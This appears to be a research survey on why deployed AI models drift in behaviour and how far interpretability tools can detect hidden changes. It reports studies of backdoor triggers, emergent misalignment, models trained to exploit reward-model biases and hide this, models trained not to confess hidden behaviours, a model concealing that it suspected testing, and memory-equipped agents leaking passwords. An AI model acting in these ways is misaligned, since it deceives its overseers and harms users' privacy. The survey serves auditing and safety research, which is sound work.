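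Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured growth over time most carefully, in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They gave office assistants a long series of routine messages, copied the memory after every 200, and put the same 40 requests to each copy. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe, the unsafe part came from memory, and the same model without memory answered safely. One assistant had processed emails that offered severance pay of £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. It summarised these in memory as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

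In tests on invented records from a medical practice and a university, violations rose as the memory grew. Designs that search the whole history reached violation rates of 30% to 50% of requests, while a design that kept mainly recent messages stayed at about 10% to 20%. These rates are high partly because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot run. With randomly chosen requests, violations also rose as the memory grew, but the rates were lower.

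Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work on a developer's own computer, using four models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each agent had a saved note describing a workflow that would expose passwords, and the researchers surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes. The agents exposed more passwords as the routine notes grew, and never flagged the problem. The rates are rough because each of the 20 test tasks counts for five percentage points. The routine notes were full of talk about settings and services, which may have made handling credentials look normal. The experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of length, so the apparent conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that length alone does little may not be real.

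### Different users and a changed world

An assistant with no memory and only short conversations can still do worse this month than last if the requests or their correct answers change. If x is a request and y is its correct answer, covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of requests, while the correct answer to each request stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), which means the same request now has a different correct answer.

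Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy requests and 70% of hard ones, and that hard requests make up 10% of its traffic. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%.

Users discover that it can handle difficult questions and begin to send more of them. When hard requests reach 40% of traffic, accuracy is

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%.

The error rate has doubled, from 7.5% to 15%, although the model and its accuracy on each kind of request are unchanged. Anyone who records accuracy separately for easy and hard requests can see this. They can also weight the new accuracy figures by the old mix of requests, which gives 92.5% overall again and shows that the drop in accuracy came entirely from the change in the mix.

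A fixed set of test questions protects against covariate shift, but it can detect concept drift only if someone also keeps the expected answers up to date. Suppose a shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, but its chatbot still works from the old policy. A customer who asks about returning a lamp after 45 days gets the same "no" as before, which is now wrong. The chatbot would still get full marks if it were graded against last year's answers.

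Memory can make concept drift worse. When a database changes without notifying the agent, notes based on the old contents remain in memory. These notes still closely match new questions, so retrieval by similarity keeps finding them, as *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) explains. Even a direct correction may not be enough. In one of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' examples, an email thread corrected a postal code, but the assistant still replied with the old one from its memory.

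Real traffic mixes these causes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, from January 2000 to August 2001, as the company approached collapse. Total violations rose both for the assistant with memory and for one without. The researchers attribute the rise in both to increasingly sensitive emails. A running total cannot fall, so the rise alone does not establish this, but the violations by the assistant without memory show that memory was not the source of them all. The researchers therefore tested copies of the memory with fixed requests.

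### One request, eighty answers

A model sometimes answers the same request differently even when its memory and the outside world are unchanged and the software picks no token at random. In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

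Because computers round numbers, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,230 + 4 to 1,230, and adding another 4 would again give 1,230. If it added the two 4s first, it would then add 8 to 1,230 and round the result to 1,240. In a language model, such a difference can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

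The variation comes from how the server groups requests. It handles several customers' requests together as a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the user cannot see. Many engineers had blamed the chips, whose processors work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time, but Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a chip and got exactly the same result each time.

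Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The rewritten operations are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. The research organisation LMSYS soon added the method to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and described the work in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

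Without such a fix, a sound test has to allow for how much the same system's answers vary, even at temperature zero. This variation may also change over time. If a server handles larger batches at busy times, some answers could become more common in the afternoon than at night.

### When the judges change

Users sometimes report a decline that nobody can find in the model, possibly because they have come to expect more. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using 1.26 million votes cast on the website Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Visitors to the site write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and choose the better one or vote that both are bad. The versions of the models in the study were fixed.

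Voters became harder to satisfy even when comparing the same two models. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average level of 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes both in mid-to-late 2023 and in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But voters' view of which model was better did not change. When they picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model just as often at the end of the period as at the start.

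A change in who was voting does not explain this, because votes from the same internet address became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The models on the site were improving quickly, and Chen and colleagues think voters judged older models by the standard of newer ones.

Another possible explanation is covariate shift, since people may have started to ask harder questions. Chen and colleagues had labels for each prompt's language, subject and difficulty, and adjusting for these reduced the trend only to 1.63 points. It was still 1.30 points among easy, single-message prompts in English. But the data did not include the prompts, so questions may have become harder in ways the labels miss. The data also cannot separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew steadily over the same months. They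 end in August 2024.

This gives companies one reason to expect steady complaints about models that have not changed, like those that made Anthropic slow to recognise its real faults in August 2025. Chen and colleagues offer a way to distinguish such complaints from real faults. "Both are bad" votes rose significantly for 17 of the 18 fixed models with enough data, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. Subtracting the trend in votes on other models reduced that average to 0.19 points. This subtraction should remove most of the effect of a general rise in expectations but leave the effect of a fault in one model.

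### What a log of model changes would miss

Even a complete log of changes to the model would not be enough to explain any of these shifts. An investigator would need the full text the model received, dated copies of the agent's memory, a record of how the mix of requests and the correct answers had changed, and sometimes the batch size. For a shop's chatbot, the shop would hold most of these records, but only the company running the model could supply the batch size.

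## Why can a model's behaviour not be read off its weights?

Anyone with a complete copy of a model's weights can run it to compute the probability of each possible next token after a given input. But each input needs a new calculation, and most questions about behaviour cover many inputs, such as whether the model ever recommends a fraudulent product or whether last week's update made it more flattering. To answer these questions from the weights, an investigator needs a way to draw general conclusions from billions of numbers without running the model on every input.

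No engineer chose the model's weights individually. People specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. This field tries to work out the calculations inside a model. Some of the obstacles it faces would remain even with perfect tools, while others come from the limits of current tools.

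### Too many inputs to check

A claim about a model's behaviour is usually a claim about every possible input. "The assistant never reveals a password" means that no text, in any language, leads to a reply containing one. Even a million harmless replies would not prove this, because a single counterexample among the untested inputs would refute it.

Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever it reads a particular sequence of five tokens. With Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁵ possible sequences. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 1.1 billion years.

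The weights determine how the model responds to the trigger, so in that sense they contain it, but finding it can be hard even in a simple network. Many networks consist of units, or neurons, that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. A common type, called ReLU, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1, which is the logical operation AND, and 1 − a gives NOT. These two operations are enough to build any logical formula, so every formula has a network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true.

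Asking whether any input makes such a network output 1 is therefore the same as asking whether the formula can ever be true. This problem, called satisfiability, is NP-complete, so computer scientists expect no method to solve it quickly in every case. Better tools would not remove this limit, but it concerns the worst case, and a particular trained model may have a structure that makes a particular question easy.

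### Features that share space

A model would be easier to read if each neuron stood for one feature, such as "this text is in French". According to Anthropic (2023), researchers had largely given up on this idea because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

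The leading explanation has been superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Suppose a model has only two activations in which to record three features: French, computer code and medicine. It can give each feature an arrow in the plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)
Code = (−½, √3/2)
Medicine = (−½, −√3/2)

The model stores the features that are present by adding their arrows. To read one feature, it multiplies the stored pair by that feature's arrow, number by number, and adds the two results. Multiplying an arrow by itself this way gives 1, and multiplying it by either of the others gives −½. If French is present with strength a and the other two features with strengths b and c, the reading for French is a − b/2 − c/2.

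| Features present | Stored pair | Readings: French, code, medicine | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Code | (−0.5, 0.87) | −½, 1, −½ | 0, 1, 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. With two, the model still identifies the right ones, but at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel completely. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more arrows than it has dimensions, all nearly at right angles to each other, so each pair interferes much less than in this example.

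Looking at the two activations one at a time would confuse an investigator, because the first falls to −½ for both code and medicine and so has no single meaning. Someone who knew the three arrows could decode the two together, but a model does not come with a list of its arrows. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to recover such a list.

This makes superposition mostly a problem of technique, though a small part of it is a limit in principle, because two numbers cannot determine three unknowns. Adding the same amount to all three feature strengths leaves the two stored numbers unchanged, so any decoder has to assume that few features are present at once.

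### One behaviour, many sets of weights

Investigators could try to avoid interpretation altogether and simply measure how far the weights have moved. But weights can change a great deal without affecting behaviour. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the output:

output = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 5 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

If the inputs are 2 and 1, the output is 3 × 3 + 5 × 3 = 24. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes the order of the numbers in the file but not the sum. The number of possible orders for a layer of 1,000 units has 2,568 digits.

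The units can also be rescaled. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's input weights by c and dividing its output weight by c has no effect. With c = 4 for the first unit, the network becomes

output = 0.75 · ReLU(8x₁ − 4x₂) + 5 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The first term is now 0.75 × 12, which is still 9, so the output is still 24. Many current language models use a different kind of unit, which passes one sum through a curve and multiplies the result by a second sum. The weights of the second sum can be rescaled in the same way.

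If a model's units are reordered, the weight files from before and after will differ greatly, although the function is mathematically identical. On a real computer, the reordering can still change the last digits of the result, because of the same rounding effect that gave Thinking Machines 80 different answers about Richard Feynman.

Models trained separately differ in more complicated ways. *Features of SAEs are universal* describes an experiment with nine copies of a small language model, Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random start. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) fitted to one copy failed badly on the others. The post's explanation is that the copies had learned the same functions but expressed them in coordinates rotated by an unknown amount. If so, a description of one copy's activations can't be used on another until someone finds the rotation.

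Better tools will not make the size of a weight change a reliable measure of the change in behaviour. But investigators can handle the simple cases, where units have only been reordered or rescaled, by putting the units into a standard order and scale before comparing weights. Fine-tuning normally leaves the units in place anyway, because it starts from the existing weights.

### A small edit with wide effects

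Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* (2025) examines how little fine-tuning is needed to cause it.

The experiments used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights alone and add a small trained part beside them. The smallest possible adapter has rank one and consists of two lists of numbers, A and B:

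new output = Wx + s · B(A · x)

Here x is the list of activations entering one layer's weights, W, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Multiplying x by A gives a single number, which sets how much of B to add to the output. The researchers think of A as an "if" and B as a "then".

A single rank-one adapter in one layer made Qwen2.5-14B broadly misaligned. The adapter has fewer than 19,000 trained numbers, while the model has more than 14 billion weights. A version with nine such adapters gave misaligned answers to 11.25% of a set of ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A much larger modification, with 336 adapters of rank 32, raised this only to 18.8%.

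The adapter is small only in the sense that it is simple to write down. When multiplied out, it changes all 71 million weights in the matrix it is attached to, although in a single pattern. Its scale can also be large. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) set it to 256, following the earlier work, when they repeated the experiment for *An Emergent Mirage*. The result shows that a very simple change can have broad effects, but it is weaker evidence about changes that are small in magnitude.

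Even an expert might not have recognised this change in the weights. In the 2025 experiments, researchers had found a direction for misalignment by subtracting a model's average activations during good answers from those during bad ones. Removing that direction from the nine-adapter model cut misaligned answers from 11.25% to between 0% and 1%. But the B list of the single adapter, which also caused misalignment, was almost perpendicular to that direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). A search of the new weights for the known direction would therefore have found almost nothing. The two directions had more similar effects on later activations, with a similarity of 0.42.

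Knowing the training data doesn't necessarily help either. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that training on narrow data would cause general misalignment. The paper's explanation is that general misalignment is more stable and efficient than misalignment confined to one subject, and fits the training data better. A model can learn the narrow version, but in these experiments that required an added penalty on changes to its output probabilities.

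Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment by training a model on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice and on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again after recovering. The length of the answers, as well as their content, therefore affected how far the model's behaviour moved.

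Rao and colleagues also tracked the adapter's weights during training, because earlier work had reported that these turned sharply when misalignment appeared. They saw such a turn at about step 200 of the first round, but not in later rounds. Across training, sharp turns did not consistently match changes in behaviour, so they would be an unreliable warning.

### More than one explanation

When researchers find an explanation of a network's behaviour, it may be only one of many. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with networks small enough to search completely. They trained one to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking for "either, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

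The network had two hidden layers of three units each and 18 connections, so there were at most 262,144 ways to keep some connections and remove the rest. The researchers looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way of matching its units to logical operations that was consistent with the units' activations. This produced 45,543 matchings, about 536 per circuit, and most of them contradicted each other.

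They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that could be carrying out its intermediate steps. They then altered those units' activations and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. Many researchers consider such interventions especially strong evidence. With only two candidate algorithms, 159 matches between units and steps passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

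When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to do several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

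These are toy networks, and language models may be different. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who claims the problem disappears at a larger scale would have to show why. They also point out that a single correct explanation isn't always necessary, because any explanation that predicts behaviour may be enough.

The choice of explanation matters more when a model can change silently. Suppose an update alters a connection that belongs to only some of the 85 circuits. All 85 give the same account of what the network did before the update, but they can lead to different predictions about what it will do afterwards.

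Stricter criteria might rule out many explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest, for example, that an explanation should also have to justify what it leaves out. But searching for explanations is hard. Each additional connection doubles the number of possible subnetworks, so a network with only 300 connections has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adolfi and colleagues studied the problem mathematically in 2024 and found that many versions of it are intractable, some even if an approximate answer would do. More modest questions about circuits are easier.

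In practice, researchers usually test one component at a time and keep those that seem to matter. This is much faster but can go wrong when two units do the same job. Removing just one changes nothing, so researchers may conclude that neither matters.

A convincing explanation may also be an artefact of the method. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect similar cases from AI in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

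### Are neurons mixed after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenges the idea that neurons are hopelessly mixed, arguing that researchers misread the original evidence. Part of that evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

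Inception v1, the model with the cat-and-car neuron, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

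In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata split each neuron into two halves, its positive activations and its negative ones. About 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job that grew, but a stricter reader could count two. Cammarata also warns that the figure varies with how many weak activations one includes, and offers it only as a rough guide.

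Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers still concede that some neurons are truly mixed.

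In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examine what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about a Gospel. It contributes the name John both times, since the program is called John the Ripper, so it looks mixed only when judged by what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron can be active in unrelated situations without contributing unrelated concepts at once. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

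In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that a model could be described as sparsely with its neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the shared list of activations that each layer reads from and adds to. Linsefors argues that there is much more need to save space there, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The picture of three arrows would then fit the residual stream but mislead about the neurons.

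The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), posted under the name inneratom-ai, extends Goodfire's test to 23 open models. It measures how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear label, nobody could read 286,000 labels for each token and work out what the model would do.

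Another objection concerns the choice of texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the labels would hold for gibberish, system prompts and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for hidden behaviour, because a rare trigger is unlikely to appear in ordinary text. The recent work makes a good case that neurons are more readable than most researchers believed in 2023, but it has not yet shown that reading them is enough to predict a model's behaviour.

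### What readable neurons would mean for detecting change

If Cammarata and the Anthropic researchers are right, anyone who has a model from both before and after fine-tuning can compare the two versions neuron by neuron. A neuron normally keeps its place during fine-tuning, so an investigator can check what activated it and what it contributed in each version, without training a sparse autoencoder for either. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* on models that had been given hidden behaviours, and it helped an auditor find those behaviours. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so many of the old labels should remain useful.

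The rank-one adapter would be a good test. Each neuron in the layer adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation. The adapter shifts all 13,824 of these lists along the same direction, B, by different amounts. Anyone comparing the two versions would notice this pattern immediately. They would then have to work out what B does, and matching it against a known direction for misalignment could fail, as the similarity of 0.04 showed. They would still have to run the model to find out which inputs bring out the new behaviour.

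## How much of a single model can present interpretability tools recover?

An investigator with only the current version of a model cannot compare it with an earlier one, but can still run it and study its activations. Existing tools can detect a chosen property in the activations, break them into features, translate them into English, or trace how the model reached one answer. Each tool recovers only part of what the model is doing. In a large test with deliberately altered models, well-designed questioning uncovered more hidden behaviours than any tool that used the models' internals.

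### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. To build one for flattery, researchers run the model on texts that people have labelled as flattering or not, and record the activations at one layer. They then look for the list of numbers w and the constant b that best separate the two groups:

p(flattery) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, and w · h means multiplying each number in w by the matching number in h and adding the results. The probe gives an 88% probability of flattery when w · h + b is 2, and 12% when it is −2.

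Probes take very little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. But researchers must first think to look for a property, such as flattery, and collect examples of it. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which the model may never use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can remove the direction w from the activations and see if the behaviour changes. Removing a direction this way nearly eliminated the misaligned answers of the fine-tuned Qwen model with nine adapters.

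### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the calculation and the loss, which training tries to make small, as follows:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec
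loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · R(z)

The list z holds the strength of each feature, and σ is a function such as ReLU that prevents negative strengths. Each column of W_dec is one feature's arrow, and adding the arrows in proportion to their strengths gives the reconstruction, ĥ. The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows as more features are active, often the sum of the strengths, and α sets its weight. Many newer SAEs, called TopK, have no such penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

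The penalty can make an SAE learn features that the model does not use separately. In the earlier picture with three arrows, French and code together gave the stored pair (0.5, 0.87). An SAE with those three arrows can rebuild this pair using two features at strength 1, for a penalty of 2α. An SAE with a fourth arrow pointing at (0.5, 0.87) needs only one feature, for a penalty of α. If French text about code is common enough, the SAE may well learn a dictionary entry for the combination.

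After training, people or another language model label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. The labels can describe only what the dictionary captures, and dictionaries leave a lot out. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated the loss by replacing one layer's activations with the best reconstructions then available. The model usually became as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Replacing several layers could do more damage. The estimate is now old and relies on extrapolated scaling curves, but it shows how a small reconstruction error can hide a large loss of ability.

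SAEs can also fail on concepts they seem to have learned. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead, a problem they call absorption. Anyone using the general feature as a detector would miss such cases without knowing it. A larger dictionary may also split a feature such as "bank" into separate features for investment banks and river banks. In a badly tuned SAE, 10% to 50% of the features may hardly ever activate.

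For these reasons, Barez and colleagues recommend considering probes when an investigator already knows which concept matters. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared plain probes with probes built on SAE features for detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The plain probes did better, especially on kinds of messages that were not in the training data.

### The same dictionary, trained twice

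A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training from random weights. If its features were the model's true components, a second SAE trained from different random weights should find the same ones.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, then matched each feature in one with a counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the weights that detect the feature and the direction that represents it. The SAEs shared 42% of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

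Many unshared features made sense to a reader. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a short description of it predicted well when it would activate. Its counterpart in the other SAE responded to a few letters inside longer words. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the others.

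Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement between SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, though most features recurred either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The smaller dictionaries probably explain part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

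The features that almost never recurred mattered little for the model's predictions. Because they activate less often than the stable features, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them, and this still harmed the predictions much less. Many of these unstable features responded to word fragments or punctuation. Their arrows lay in roughly the same region of the activation space in each SAE, so the SAEs seem to have divided that region in different ways.

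This is reassuring for people studying a model's ordinary behaviour, but less so for those looking for rare behaviour. An SAE trained on ordinary text is unlikely to learn a feature that activates only after a hidden trigger.

### Tracing one answer

Probes and SAEs describe activations at one place in the model, but a person investigating a strange answer usually wants to know how the model produced it. In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs for this purpose in *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces the model's layers of neurons with transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict a layer's output from that layer's input, so its features describe what the layer does.

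Researchers run the original model on one prompt and keep its attention fixed as it was on that run. At each layer they add a correction equal to the transcoder's error. The remaining calculation then consists of simple sums. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source and w(s→t) is the total weight of the paths between them. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If a feature for Texas has strength 2 and its weight towards "Austin" is 1.5, it adds 3 to that token's score. A feature for naming capital cities, with strength 1 and weight 2, adds another 2.

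The full graph is far too large to read. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits it to the 7,500 most influential features and then removes weak connections. People still have to group what is left and decide what each group means.

With its corrections, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that prompt, because the corrections differ for every input. The match is therefore not evidence that the transcoders have captured the model's calculation. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers relied on the transcoders alone in an 18-layer model, the most probable next token matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts. The graph also takes the model's attention as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another.

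When Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, its researchers got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A shop's manager might learn from a graph that the chatbot refused one refund because the order number was missing. The manager would still need graphs or test messages for many other refusals to learn whether this was a general rule.

### Putting activations into words

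Other tools produce text directly. The simplest, the logit lens, compares activations from the middle of the model with the stored list for each token, a comparison the model normally makes only at the end. It outputs the words the model seems to be moving towards. Newer lenses first estimate how activations at that layer usually affect later ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one of these lenses by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings. The improved lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

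An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model that answers questions about activations. Researchers put the activations in the copy's prompt along with a question in ordinary English, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both get a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that English replaces the SAE's dictionary, so nobody has to label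 features afterwards.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with independent methods, which was necessary because the training rewards only reconstruction, so a fluent description may contain false claims. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes the same weakness in activation oracles.

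Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The activations evidently held information that the model could not report when asked directly.

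Every test score rose during the first 100 of 500 training rounds, but after that the descriptions became less likely to reveal the period of a book or the method the model had used for a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help more with reconstruction. Repeating the original text word for word, for instance, could earn a high reward. They reduced false claims by having another model check the descriptions in a short final stage of training, but when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

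Questions about what would change a model's behaviour were harder still. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option 30 times and then a wrong one. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they used the NLA to judge whether the square had misled it. None of their improvements to the NLA clearly helped with this. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and similar tools predicted whether a prompt edit would change the model's behaviour no better than reading the transcript did. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

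Another obstacle is that running an NLA on every token of a long conversation takes too much compute. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens. This made it easier to notice that Qwen was inventing facts, because the signs appeared throughout the invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to recover, because that signal was concentrated at the start of the reply.

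### Searching for a hidden behaviour

Someone who suspects a silent change needs to find a behaviour that nobody has described. Researchers simulate this task by training a model to behave oddly, teaching it to hide the behaviour, and asking others to investigate.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model uncovered the objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), these three relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data failed. That team also had no access to the model's internals, so the exercise does not show how much such access helps on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested automated investigators on a deliberately misaligned model.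 Investigators equipped with NLAs did better than those using the comparison methods, and could succeed without the training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested many more models. The researchers made versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering everyone or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 56 altered models.

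The investigator, another AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the altered model and set the altered model's system prompt. In most runs it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, so the rates below are more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how often an audit would succeed.

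| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus the model continuing many varied raw texts | 58.0% |
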